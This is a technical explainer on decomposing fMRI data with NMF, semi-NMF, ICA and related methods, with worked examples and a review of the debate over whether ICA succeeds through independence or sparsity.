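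But a fall in BOLD does not always mean less neural activity. In *Inverted optical intrinsic response accompanied by decreased cerebral blood flow*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2016) stimulated cats' eyes electrically and found that reduced blood flow in the visual cortex was related to both inhibition and excitation. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* cites substantial evidence linking a lower signal to inhibition, but also suggestions that very large increases in activity, such as seizures, can lower it.

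Negative responses can be informative, whatever their cause. *Negative BOLD fMRI Response in the Visual Cortex Carries Precise Stimulus-Specific Information* tested this with flickering patterns that moved across the visual field in small steps. Regions where the signal fell could distinguish positions only 0.19 degrees apart, and were nearly as precise as regions where it rose.

### Clipping, shifting and splitting

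To use NMF on such data, an analyst has to do something about the negative values. One option is to clip them, which means setting them to zero. Another is to add a constant that makes everything non-negative. Suppose a single source raises one voxel and lowers another by the same amount, with the map (1, −1) and weights of 1, 3 and 2 at three time points:

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Patterns needed |
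|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | (1, −1) | (3, −3) | (2, −2) | One, but not a non-negative one |
| Clipped at zero | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | One: (1, 0) |
| Raised by 3 | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | (5, 1) | Two, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

Clipping removes the second voxel from the network. In the visual experiment, it would have discarded the position information in every region where the signal fell. Leaving the negative values in place has almost the same effect, because WH can't go below zero, so its closest fit to a negative reading is zero. In *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks*, Xie, Douglas and colleagues (2016) note that NMF suppresses negative BOLD in this way. In their comparison, NMF was the least accurate method for identifying what volunteers were doing.

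Shifting keeps the information but splits one source into two components, which someone could mistake for separate networks that alternate. The components are also not unique. The ratios in the shifted data run from 0 to 1/2, so the second pattern could just as well be (2, 1) as (0, 1). In a whole scan, the added constant is like the stick figure's torso because it is present in every voxel of every image.

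A less damaging option is to give each voxel two columns, one for rises and one for falls. Hoyer did this with photographs of natural scenes, separating positive from negative contrast much as the retina does. The source in the example then has a single non-negative pattern, (1, 0, 0, 1), which means a rise in the first voxel and a fall in the second. But if the source's weight changes sign during the scan, the first voxel falls and the second rises, so NMF needs a second pattern for the same source.

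### Data that suit NMF better

Non-negativity makes most sense for quantities that add up and for which zero means absence. In satellite images, for instance, light from different materials on the ground adds up in each pixel, and no material can cover a negative area. Fu and colleagues describe how some pixels contain only one material, which makes it possible to identify the materials exactly.

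Some brain measurements are closer to this than a BOLD time series is. One candidate is the size of a voxel's response to each of many pictures, provided that few responses are negative, because different voxels fail to respond to different pictures, which creates zeros. Structural measures such as grey matter volume or thickness can't be negative. Xie and colleagues mention that they previously applied NMF to a combination of MRI, fMRI and other measures from people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

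However, data can be non-negative without helping NMF find the true parts. Cortical thickness, for example, is above zero everywhere and differs only moderately between people, so the data form a narrow cone, just like raw BOLD. Many different sets of non-negative parts would fit these data, because there are no zeros or near-zero values to narrow the choice.

### Constraining only one factor

*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Local Similarity Learning* (2019) describes the usual version of semi-NMF, in which only the weights must be non-negative and the data and patterns can have either sign. In the example, it would return the true map (1, −1) with weights of 1, 3 and 2, without altering the data first. Semi-NMF also suits language models, whose activations take both signs. However, a network whose activity rises above and falls below its baseline would still need two patterns, one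 the negative of the other.

Semi-NMF drops the constraint on the patterns, which makes the answer less certain because the axes no longer limit how wide the cone can be. Donoho and Stodden note that any cone enclosing the data then lies inside a wider one, so there are always infinitely many solutions. Choosing one requires a further assumption, commonly that the narrowest cone is correct. For the two voxels with ratios from 1/2 to 2, this assumption gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). With two sources, the narrowest cone is correct only if each source was active alone in some image.

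With more sources, the requirement is milder. Fu and colleagues report a proof that a version of the narrowest-cone rule finds the true factors as long as the weights spread as far as the ice-cream cone and slightly beyond, even if the patterns contain negative values and no zeros. When they tested this version on artificial data whose patterns included negative values, it recovered the weights almost perfectly, while ordinary NMF failed. However, their method took 25 to 50 times as long, and the data contained no noise.

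*Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis* (2026) applies a related idea to tables of connections between brain regions. Only the weights that measure how strongly each region belongs to each network have to be non-negative. The theorem it relies on guarantees a unique answer only if every network has at least one region that belongs to no other network. The remaining regions can belong to any number of networks.

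## How does ICA separate sources, and are brain maps independent?

ICA allows negative values in both the maps and the weights, and it lets maps overlap. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, which could not distinguish the two sources 60 degrees apart from mixtures of them. ICA also uses the shape of the distributions, such as how many voxels have extreme values, and this is enough to find the sources if they are statistically independent.

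### Independence and zero correlation

Pick a voxel at random and read its value in two brain maps. The maps are independent if one value gives no information about the other. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, put this exactly: the chance that the first value lies in some range is the same whatever range the second value lies in. The probability of any pair of values is then a product:

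p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁) × p(s₂).

Zero correlation is a much weaker condition than independence. Suppose the first map is −1 in a third of the voxels, 0 in another third and 1 in the rest. The second map is 1 wherever the first is −1 or 1, and 0 elsewhere. The maps are uncorrelated because the voxels at −1 cancel those at 1, but the first map determines the second. PCA could therefore return them as separate components even though they are not independent.

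If each map only marks voxels as on or off, independence fixes how much the maps overlap. Two networks that each cover 10% of the brain are independent only if they overlap in exactly 1% of the brain. A larger overlap makes their maps positively correlated, and having no overlap also breaks independence, because a voxel in one network then cannot be in the other. For very small networks the required overlap is close to zero, so small, separate networks are nearly independent. This later led to a dispute over whether ICA succeeds on fMRI because of independence or sparsity.

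### Centring and whitening

To find independent maps, ICA treats the voxels as samples. Subtracting each image's mean makes every row of X average zero. PCA then reduces the table to the number of components the analyst wants. Dividing each remaining row by its standard deviation completes the whitening and gives a new table, Z, whose rows are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

Whitening leaves far fewer decompositions to choose from. Suppose the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and write Z = BS, where B is the mixing that remains. With V voxels,

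ZZᵀ/V = B(SSᵀ/V)Bᵀ = BBᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Only a rotation, possibly with a reflection, satisfies BBᵀ = I. Before whitening, the unknown Q could be any invertible matrix, but now only the angle is missing.

In the example with sources 60 degrees apart, the time courses t₁ and t₂ are independent rather than the maps, but the algebra is the same. PCA returned 0.87 × (t₁ + t₂) and 0.5 × (t₂ − t₁), with standard deviations of 1.22 and 0.71. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives 0.71 × (t₁ + t₂) and 0.71 × (t₂ − t₁), which are the true time courses rotated by 45 degrees. That angle can't be determined from the covariance, because any further rotation would also give uncorrelated time courses with variance 1.

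### Finding the angle

Sums of independent quantities tend to look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. ICA therefore rotates the whitened data until the outputs are as non-Gaussian as possible. One measure is the excess kurtosis, which for an output y with mean 0 and variance 1 is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3,

where E means the average over all samples. Take two independent sources with variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis k, and look at the mixture y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. When we expand y⁴, independence removes every term with an odd power of a source, which leaves

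E[y⁴] = (k + 3) cos⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + (k + 3) sin⁴θ.

The parts without k add up to 3(cos²θ + sin²θ)², which is 3, so

kurt(y) = k(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

At 0 degrees, y is the first source and has kurtosis k. The kurtosis falls to 0.63k at 30 degrees and k/2 at 45 degrees, then rises back to k at 90 degrees, where y is the second source. In the example, whitening left the time courses at 45 degrees, the worst possible angle. Rotating them until the kurtosis is largest recovers t₁ and t₂. If k is negative, the algorithm minimizes the kurtosis instead.

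This fails if both sources are Gaussian, because k is then zero, which makes the kurtosis zero at every angle. A scatter plot of two such sources with equal variance is a round cloud that looks the same at every rotation. ICA can still separate the sources if only one is Gaussian, since that one is what remains after the others are found. Pierre Comon set out the general result in 1994. Independent sources are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian and, as Lundervold adds, the mixing matrix has full rank, meaning that no source's weights are a combination of the others'. *An Overview of ICA/BSS-Based Application to Alzheimer’s Brain Signal Processing* (Yang, Pilozzi and Huang, 2021) credits Comon with coining the term ICA.

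ICA leaves only the order, sign and scale of the components undetermined, which is harmless. The order is undetermined because the angles 0 and 90 degrees are equally good, and the sign is undetermined because multiplying y by −1 does not change y⁴.

Comon's result assumes that the sources are independent. If they aren't, the algorithm still returns the most non-Gaussian rotation it can find, and nothing in the output shows that the rotation is wrong.

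### FastICA and Infomax

Daubechies and colleagues call FastICA and Infomax the two most used ICA algorithms for fMRI. They search for the rotation differently.

FastICA maximises non-Gaussianity directly. In the version based on kurtosis, it starts from a random direction w in the whitened data and repeats the step

w ← E[z(wᵀz)³] − 3w,

rescaling w to length 1 each time. Here z stands for one column of Z. If the sources are independent and have equal kurtosis, each step cubes the weight of every source, apart from a common factor. Starting 30 degrees from the first source, the weights are 0.87 and 0.5. One step changes them to 0.98 and 0.19, and a second to 1.00 and 0.01, so the angle falls from 30 degrees to less than half a degree. To find several components at once, the algorithm updates several directions together and keeps them at right angles.

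This version works for both super-Gaussian and sub-Gaussian sources, as long as their kurtosis isn't zero. But because it raises values to the fourth power, a voxel ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10,000 to the sum, while a voxel one standard deviation away adds 1, so a few outliers can determine the angle. FastICA also offers measures that grow more slowly with distance from the mean.

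Infomax, which Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1995, passes each output c through an S-shaped curve,

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶜ),

which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. It then adjusts the unmixing until the squeezed values fill that range as evenly as possible. For two outputs, the evenness is the joint entropy

H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the squeezed outputs and I is their mutual information, which is zero only if they are independent. The adjustments stop when each output is uncorrelated with the squeezed version of every other output, which is a stricter condition than ordinary zero correlation.

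The curve also builds in an assumption about the sources, because an output fills the range evenly only if its values follow the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a Gaussian (excess kurtosis 1.2). Standard Infomax therefore suits super-Gaussian sources, such as maps with a few very active voxels, and can fail on sub-Gaussian ones. Other versions of Infomax can handle both.

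### Why fMRI researchers look for independent maps

The model X = AS allows two kinds of ICA. Spatial ICA makes the rows of S, the maps, as independent as possible. Temporal ICA does the same for the columns of A, the time courses. For a five-minute scan, they compare as follows:

| | Independent | Samples | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ICA | Maps | 150,000 voxels | Time courses |
| Temporal ICA | Time courses | 150 images | Maps |

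The number of samples matters because ICA depends on the shape of a distribution, which is harder to estimate than its variance. An estimate of a Gaussian's excess kurtosis is typically off by about 0.4 with 150 independent samples and by about 0.01 with 150,000. The real errors are larger because neighbouring voxels and successive images resemble one another, but spatial ICA still has far more data than temporal ICA.

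A second disadvantage of temporal ICA is that the BOLD response lasts many seconds, so each measurement combines neural activity from many earlier moments. Sums tend to be more Gaussian than the signals added together, so this mixing removes some of the non-Gaussianity that temporal ICA needs to separate sources.

### The first fMRI experiments

*Analysis of fMRI Data by Blind Separation Into Independent Spatial Components* (McKeown, Makeig and colleagues, 1998) applied Infomax to eight six-minute scans of four volunteers. Three did the Stroop task, silently naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. The fourth kept a word in mind while adding sevens to a number. Each scan alternated between 40 seconds of the task and 40 seconds of an easier control condition. Each scan had about 144 images, and Infomax returned about as many components.

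In every scan, exactly one component closely followed the alternation, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.94. Infomax had no information about the timing of the task, so this match is external evidence for the component. The component ranked between 14th and 41st by its contribution to the data, so an analyst who kept only the top ten would have missed it. Other components appeared to reflect head movement, slow drifts and possibly pulse or breathing. Many of the smallest looked like noise and changed when McKeown and colleagues ran the algorithm again on the same scan.

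They also tried PCA and Comon's own method, which maximises the sum of the outputs' squared kurtosis. Infomax produced the component that best matched the Stroop task, followed by Comon's method and then PCA. Choosing the best of many components inflates each correlation, but that can't explain PCA's lower score, because PCA had just as many to choose from. McKeown and colleagues took the ranking as support for spatial independence. However, the S-shaped curve also favours sparse maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate independence as the cause.

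Another test added a weak artificial signal, with three cycles instead of four, to four small regions in a real scan, so the correct answer was known. One ICA component recovered every affected voxel and only two others. Correlating each voxel with the added signal's exact time course found only 10.7% of the affected voxels at the usual threshold. When the threshold was lowered until correlation selected as many voxels as ICA, two thirds of the selected voxels were false positives. This shows that ICA can find a weak source without being given its timing. But the artificial regions were small and unlike the real task map, so the two maps were close to independent from the start.

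### Friston's objection

McKeown and colleagues justified spatial independence by arguing that the areas a task activates should be unrelated to those affected by head movement, pulse or scanner noise. This argument is plausible for separating brain activity from artefacts, but less convincing for separating brain networks from each other, because they consist of the same tissue and may share some regions.

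Friston (1998) criticised the use of ICA on fMRI in *Modes or models*. The dispute was partly about whether brain networks have independent maps. Harrison, Woolrich and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Probabilistic Functional Modes from resting state fMRI*, say that such doubts arose almost as soon as researchers adopted spatial ICA. They quote the main objection, that different large-scale dynamics "can share a substantial anatomical infrastructure". Daubechies and colleagues likewise see no physical reason for different activity patterns to have independent maps.

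*Response from Martin McKeown, Makeig, Brown, Jung, Kindermann, Bell and Sejnowski* (1998) argued that independent maps can overlap, especially if the positive and negative regions cancel. Cancellation can make maps uncorrelated, but it is not enough to make them independent. If two networks share more voxels than expected by chance, a voxel that is active in one is more likely than average to be active in the other, whatever the signs.

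They accepted other criticisms of ICA. It might split a broad area of activity into several maps with highly correlated time courses, it might miss non-linear relationships between voxels, and it lacked straightforward statistical tests. They proposed using ICA to explore the data first and then testing specific hypotheses with other methods, so an ICA component would be a candidate unit that still has to pass a separate test.

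Their original paper had already noted that if two processes affect some of the same regions, ICA may return three or more components: one for the shared regions and one for the remaining regions of each process. An analyst who counted each component as a network would then count too many.

### Independent in space or in time

Calhoun, Adali and colleagues (2001), in *Spatial and temporal independent component analysis of functional MRI data*, investigated how much the independence assumption matters, using experiments designed to produce two predictable components. In theory, if two tasks use many of the same regions but run at unrelated times, their maps violate the assumption of spatial ICA while their time courses suit temporal ICA. If the tasks use unrelated regions but always run together, the reverse is true. If both the regions and the timing are related, neither method's assumption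 holds.

A resting scan has no task timing that could show which assumption is closer to the truth. Smith, Miller and colleagues (2012) tried temporal independence in *Temporally-independent functional modes of spontaneous brain activity*, using faster imaging and data pooled across people to get enough time points. They first ran spatial ICA with 200 components and discarded 58 as artefacts. They then ran temporal ICA on the time courses of the other 142, which gave 21 patterns they called temporal functional modes.

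The modes reappeared when the researchers split the data in half, but they differed from the networks that spatial ICA usually finds. Two of them overlapped strongly with the default mode network, a set of regions more active at rest than during most tasks, but differed from each other in important respects. The Oxford imaging group FMRIB suggests on its page *Temporal Functional Modes* that the modes may be easier to interpret biologically than the networks from spatial ICA. Agreement between halves of the data can't establish this, because spatial ICA also gives repeatable networks and the two sets differ.

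Temporal ICA also makes it harder to study how networks interact. As in PCA, its time courses are uncorrelated by construction, so they can't show which modes are connected.

Faster scanners ease the shortage of samples. *Single-subject Single-session Temporally-Independent Functional Modes of Brain Activity* computed temporal modes for individual people from images taken every 158 milliseconds, which gives about 1,900 images in five minutes instead of 150. The researchers found six modes common to their participants, but they studied only six people and described the work as exploratory. Faster sampling also doesn't remove the blur in the BOLD response, so successive images partly repeat the same information.

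### When networks share territory

Spatial ICA can return maps that overlap, although Calhoun and Adalı write that typical applications of ICA assume brain networks to be "systematically non-overlapping". *Functional Network Overlap as Revealed by fMRI Using sICA* applied spatial ICA to data from four different tasks and found extensive overlap across most or all brain regions. Some networks became more active during a task while others in the same regions became less active. But the maps that spatial ICA returns must be uncorrelated as a whole, so if the real maps are correlated, it can't recover them exactly.

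Consider two networks that each cover 10% of the brain and share 3% of it, three times as much as independence allows. Their maps have a correlation of 0.22. Their time courses t₁ and t₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Among all pairs of uncorrelated maps that fit these data exactly, Comon's criterion selects the pair in the lower half of this table, which leaves out a scale factor of 1.01:

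| | Network 1 only | Shared | Network 2 only | Time course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | t₁ |
| Source 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | t₂ |
| Component 1 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.11 | t₁ + 0.11t₂ |
| Component 2 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 1 | t₂ + 0.11t₁ |

The maps look nearly right, with slightly weaker values in the shared region and small negative values in the other network. But the estimated time courses have a correlation of 0.22, because ICA removed the correlation between the maps and introduced an equal one between the time courses. If the true time courses had a correlation of −0.22, the introduced correlation would cancel it, and the networks would seem unrelated.

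Researchers often interpret a correlation between time courses as a connection between networks, so this error can affect comparisons between people. Suppose one person's networks overlap in 1% of the brain and another's overlap in 3%, and the time courses are unrelated in both people. Separate analyses would give correlations of 0 and 0.22. The second person's networks would seem more strongly connected, although the two people differ only in how their networks are laid out.

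With more overlap, the maps themselves are wrong. If the two networks share half their area, the components that score best on Comon's criterion are one that covers both networks, strongest where they overlap, and another that raises one network as it lowers the other. This is the same false opposition that PCA produced. Longer scans and less noise would not help, because the example contains no noise.

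Harrison and colleagues cite work by Christian Beckmann showing that spatial ICA can recover strongly correlated maps from noisy data if the analyst keeps only the highest values in each map. The full maps, including their noise, are uncorrelated, but their strongest voxels can still be correlated. Harrison and colleagues question whether this works when the signal is strong or the analysis combines many people, because the maps then contain little noise.

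Overlap also seems to have limited ICA in an experiment that Daubechies and colleagues reanalysed. Volunteers had looked at pictures from eight categories, including faces, houses and shoes, which produce highly overlapping patterns in the temporal lobe. FastICA and Infomax each found a single component that followed all the picture blocks instead of separating the categories, even after the researchers joined several runs. When they analysed the blocks for each category separately, the resulting maps identified the category with 82% accuracy for FastICA and 89% for Infomax. The scans therefore contained information about the categories, but ICA did not separate it without being told which blocks belonged to which category.

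### Letting modes overlap in both space and time

Some evidence suggests that real brain networks overlap in both space and time. Karahanoğlu and Van De Ville (2015), in *Transient brain activity disentangles fMRI resting-state dynamics*, looked for moments when activity in resting scans switches on or off and grouped the regions that change together. The resulting patterns overlapped in space, and three or four were typically active at once. These patterns also depend on the assumptions of the method used to find them.

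Harrison and colleagues designed a method that doesn't require independence in space or time, and they call its components probabilistic functional modes (PFMs). For each mode, a voxel's value is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve, and there is no penalty for a voxel belonging to several modes. The method also favours time courses about as smooth as the BOLD response makes them, and it estimates a separate version of every map for each person.

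PFMs still rely on an assumption to choose among the possible decompositions, which is that many of the voxel values in each map are exactly zero. Harrison and colleagues explain that expecting smooth time courses helps to separate brain activity from noise but can't separate one mode from another, because a rotation of smooth time courses is just as smooth. PFMs therefore replace the assumption that maps are independent with the assumption that each map's values follow a particular non-Gaussian distribution.

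The comparison of the methods used simulated scans of 30 people with 25 known modes. Each mode covered about 16 of 200 small regions, and each region belonged to about two modes on average. The modes were correlated in both space and time, their layout varied between people, and the added noise had ten times the power of the signal. Each person contributed 4,800 time points, so the data had 144,000 time points in total but only 12,500 voxels.

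PFMs recovered the true modes most accurately. Spatial ICA was clearly the best of the ICA methods, even though the maps were not independent, as it assumes, and there were far more time points than voxels. Harrison and colleagues attribute this to the strongly non-Gaussian maps. Temporal ICA did relatively poorly, partly because the blurred BOLD response made the time courses more Gaussian. Running spatial ICA first, as Smith and colleagues did, did not improve temporal ICA here, but the simulation left out some of the artefacts that this step can remove.

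The methods ranked in the same order when Harrison and colleagues asked for 15 or 40 modes instead of 25. But the simulation favoured PFMs because it resembled their own model in many ways, including sparse maps that overlap and differ between people. The results are better evidence that correlated sources harm ICA than that PFMs would be this accurate in a real brain.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that repeatability is a poor guide to ICA's accuracy. They ran each method twice from different starting points. For PFMs, the modes that agreed best between runs also tended to be the most accurate. For ICA there was essentially no such relationship, and the algorithms reliably converged on relatively inaccurate answers.

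They then fitted 30 PFMs to resting scans from 209 people, again from two random starting points. Twelve modes matched across the two runs with a correlation above 0.9, five more matched with a correlation above 0.8, and the other 13 were less stable. One mode, centred on the inner surface of the parietal lobe and nearby regions, had large positive spatial correlations with four other networks. Its time course was positively correlated with some of these networks and negatively correlated with others, so networks that overlapped in space were not always active together. Neither spatial nor temporal ICA could have returned this exact set of modes, because spatial ICA sets the correlations between maps to zero and temporal ICA sets those between time courses to zero.

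## Does ICA work on fMRI because of independence or sparsity?

Daubechies and colleagues argued in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Not Select for Independence* (2009) that FastICA and Infomax do well on fMRI because both are good at finding sparse maps, in which only a few voxels are active. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013) that both algorithms look for independent sources, as their designers intended, and that the 2009 simulations do not show otherwise.

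The answer affects how far we can trust an ICA component. If ICA depends on independence, its components match the sources only when the brain's networks overlap about as much as they would by chance. If sparsity is enough, ICA could find small networks whose overlap is above or below chance, and methods designed for sparsity might find them more reliably.

### Boxes on a grid

The 2009 simulations used a square of 100 by 100 voxels and two maps, each with one rectangular active region. One box covered 1,500 voxels and the other 2,000. The maps are independent if the second box covers the same share of the first box as it does of the whole square. This happens when the boxes have 300 voxels in common, because

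300/1,500 = 2,000/10,000 = 20%.

The voxels were not simply on or off. Background voxels had random values centred on −1, and active voxels had random values centred on 2. Daubechies and colleagues mixed the two maps into two images, one with equal weights and one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and ran FastICA and Infomax on the result. They tried two positions for the second box and two amounts of spread in the active values:

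| Case | Voxels in both boxes | Spread of active values | Independent? | FastICA and Infomax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Same as background | Yes | Both succeed |
| 2 | 300 | Half the background's | Yes | Both fail |
| 3 | None | Same as background | No | Both succeed |
| 4 | None | Half the background's | No | Both succeed |

In case 2, a trace of each box remained in the other map. Cases 2 and 4 have boxes of the same size and values with the same spread, and differ only in the position of the second box. Both algorithms failed on independent maps and succeeded on dependent ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a method designed to find independent maps.

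A more flexible ICA algorithm, which estimates each map's distribution instead of assuming one, recovered the maps in case 2 and did less well in case 4, as expected.

The researchers then moved the second box diagonally in small steps, keeping the narrower spread. They did this with small boxes (covering 4% and 5% of the square), medium boxes (15% and 20%) and large boxes (48% and 50%). With small boxes, both algorithms succeeded at every position, even when the overlap was large. With medium and large boxes, FastICA did best when the maps were independent, while Infomax succeeded only when the boxes overlapped little or not at all. FastICA therefore responded to independence, but box size made much more difference to both algorithms.

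### Two wedges in the visual field

Daubechies and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on real brains. Three people lay in a scanner and watched checkerboards flash in two 120-degree wedges of a disk. One wedge stayed in place, and the other took three positions, labelled 0, 100 and 140. At position 0 the wedges were separate. At position 100 they shared 40 degrees, which made them independent within the disk, because the moving wedge covered a third of the fixed wedge and a third of the whole disk. At position 140 they overlapped more. The visual cortex preserves the layout of the visual field, so the responding areas of cortex should overlap in roughly the same proportions as the wedges.

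Each wedge was on for half of every 56-second cycle, and the second wedge lagged behind the first by an eighth, a quarter or three eighths of a cycle. In separate scans, the volunteers saw one wedge at a time, so the researchers could identify the voxels that responded to each wedge and check the components against them. Researchers can rarely check components against a known answer in fMRI.

They ran ICA on three sets of voxels: the region that responded to the full disk, the whole brain, and a region of intermediate size. The wedges at position 100 are independent only within the disk region. Adding more of the brain makes their maps sparser, because the same active voxels become a smaller fraction of the total, but it also makes them dependent.

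If independence were the main requirement, ICA should have done best at position 100 in the disk region. But position 100's advantage over the other positions there was marginal at best for Infomax and only slightly larger for FastICA. In most conditions, accuracy rose as the region grew. The scoring even favoured the disk region, because the researchers filled in zeros for the voxels outside it, and nearly all of those zeros were correct.

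Three people is a small sample, and at position 140 the results varied substantially between them. The benefit of a larger region was more consistent, and it was slightly stronger for Infomax than for FastICA. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity had the most influence and independence played "a marginal role, at best".

### Detail in the weak voxels

Their other evidence was the reanalysis of the experiment with pictures from eight categories that James Haxby and colleagues published in 2001. With each category analysed separately, Infomax reached 89% accuracy and FastICA 82%, compared with 96% in the original analysis.

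When they compared two categories, they also tried leaving out the voxels that responded most strongly to either one. Infomax still identified the category with 80% accuracy and FastICA with 73%, compared with 94% for the original method. The ICA maps therefore preserved information about the category in the weaker responses. Analysts usually discard all but the strongest voxels in an ICA map. Doing so here removed more than 60% of the remaining voxels on average and greatly reduced the accuracy.

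Daubechies and colleagues present this as a case where ICA works although its assumption "is surely violated". However, each reanalysed series contained pictures from a single category, so ICA never had to separate one category's map from another's. The result shows that ICA can produce detailed maps, but it doesn't show that ICA can separate overlapping ones.

The result also complicates the case for sparsity. If weak responses spread over many voxels carry the information about the category, a method that pushes weak values to zero may discard it. Daubechies and colleagues accept that sparsity "in the voxel domain may be elusive" in such data. They suggest describing the maps with wavelets, which are building blocks of different sizes, and looking for maps that need only a few wavelets.

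### Boxes that look almost Gaussian

Calhoun and colleagues traced the failures in the box simulations to the distribution of values in each map. For the medium and large boxes, this distribution has two peaks, one for the background and one for the active region, and an excess kurtosis close to zero. Default Infomax is designed for distributions with a single peak and heavy tails, and the version of FastICA used in 2009 relies on kurtosis, so neither suits these maps.

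ICA works with the whole map, including the background, but the 2009 paper considered only the active voxels when it described the match between Infomax's S-shaped curve and the simulated data as optimal in case 1 and slightly off in case 2. Halving the spread of the active values lowers the excess kurtosis of the whole maps from about 0.8 and 0.6 in case 1 to about 0.2 and 0.1 in case 2. This explains why the algorithms could separate the independent maps in case 1 but not in case 2.

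To test the effect of shape alone, Calhoun and colleagues generated maps with the same distributions as the original boxes and made every pair independent. They added a very large box, chosen to make the kurtosis as high as possible, which works out at about 95% of the square. They also used 100 random sets of maps, each with a different mixing matrix, where the 2009 simulations had used one mixing matrix throughout. Their error score runs from 0 for perfect separation to 1, and they count anything below 0.1 as good:

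| | Small | Medium | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis of the two maps | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.08 | 5.64, 5.64 |
| Infomax, default | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| FastICA | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Infomax, sub-Gaussian version | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| ICA-EBM | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Default Infomax did best on the very large box, which is the least sparse if we count active voxels, and failed on the medium and large boxes. The version of Infomax for sub-Gaussian sources showed the opposite pattern. ICA-EBM (ICA by entropy bound minimization), which can adapt to many shapes of distribution, separated the maps in all four cases.

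The large boxes are the clearest evidence that ICA does not need sparsity, because about half of their voxels are active. But independence was not enough for default Infomax, the algorithm many fMRI researchers were using, which had an error of 0.92 on those boxes even though the maps were independent.

The new simulations also don't explain why ICA succeeded in case 4. The maps in cases 2 and 4 have the same individual distributions, so a poor match between those distributions and the algorithm can explain why ICA failed in case 2 but not why it succeeded in case 4. Calhoun and colleagues reply that researchers already knew ICA can separate some sources that are not strictly independent. This fairly answers the claim that case 4 was surprising, but it also means that successful separation does not prove that the sources are independent.

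Their criticism of the original design is stronger. Moving a box changes how the two maps depend on each other, and resizing it changes both the sparsity and the shape of the distribution. The comparison between small, medium and large boxes therefore varied several properties at once, although Daubechies and colleagues had chosen boxes because they thought each property would be easy to vary separately.

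### A cross-shaped cloud of points

The two groups also disagreed about a scatter plot shaped like a slanted cross, in which nearly every point lies close to one of two lines. FastICA and Infomax both found the lines. Daubechies and colleagues described the sources as Gaussian, and since ICA can't separate Gaussian sources, they inferred that the algorithms had used sparsity rather than independence.

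But each source switched at random between a wide bell curve and one ten times narrower. This mixture has a sharp peak and heavy tails, so it isn't Gaussian. Calhoun and colleagues measured an excess kurtosis of 3.1 for one source and 3.5 for the other, which suits both default algorithms. They add that the sources weren't sparse either, because their values were often well away from zero.

They are right about the kurtosis, but the sources were still dependent. Whenever one source's value came from its wide curve, the other's came from its narrow one, so a large value in one made a large value in the other less likely. The plot therefore shows another case of ICA separating dependent sources, although it doesn't show that sparsity was the reason.

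### Small regions have heavy tails

Sparsity and non-Gaussianity are easy to confuse because the size of an active region affects both. Take a map in which a fraction p of the voxels are 1 and the rest are 0. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The active voxels lie 1 − p from the mean and the others lie p from it, so the average fourth power of the distance is

p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ = p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p)).

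Dividing by the square of the variance and subtracting 3 gives

excess kurtosis = (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)).

Size also determines how far two separate regions are from independence. If two maps each cover a fraction p of the voxels and don't overlap, their correlation is −p/(1 − p):

| Share of voxels that are active | Excess kurtosis | Correlation if two such maps don't overlap |
|---|---|---|
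| 5% | 15 | −0.05 |
| 21% | 0 | −0.27 |
| 50% | −2 | −1 |
| 95% | 15 | They have to overlap |

Two small, separate regions are therefore sparse, strongly super-Gaussian and nearly independent. If ICA separates them, we can't tell which of these properties made that possible. Random variation around the two levels brings the kurtosis closer to that of the variation, so the small boxes in the simulations had an excess kurtosis of about 0.8 instead of 15.

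Real networks seem to be small enough for the default algorithms. *Information Assisted Dictionary Learning for fMRI data analysis* (2018), a paper on a method that looks for sparse maps, compares published brain atlases and reports that even the least sparse networks leave roughly 85% of voxels inactive. An on/off map covering 15% of voxels has an excess kurtosis of 1.8, and maps of smaller networks have higher values. But an atlas draws a border around each network and leaves out weak activity beyond it, so it may make the networks look sparser than they are.

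### The wedges again

Calhoun and colleagues reran the box simulations but not the wedge experiment, which has a similar problem. Within the disk region, each wedge activates about a third of the voxels, and an on/off map of that size is sub-Gaussian. In a much larger region the same map is strongly super-Gaussian. The formulas above give the following values if the larger region has ten times as many voxels:

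| | Disk region | Region ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voxels active for each wedge | 33% | 3.3% |
| Excess kurtosis of each map | −1.5 | 25 |
| Correlation between maps at position 0 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| Correlation between maps at position 100 | 0 | 0.31 |

At position 0, enlarging the region makes the maps sparser, more super-Gaussian and much closer to independent, so any of these changes could explain the improvement. Position 100 is more informative because the maps there become less independent as the region grows. If accuracy still rises, the benefit of sparsity or heavy tails must outweigh the loss of independence.

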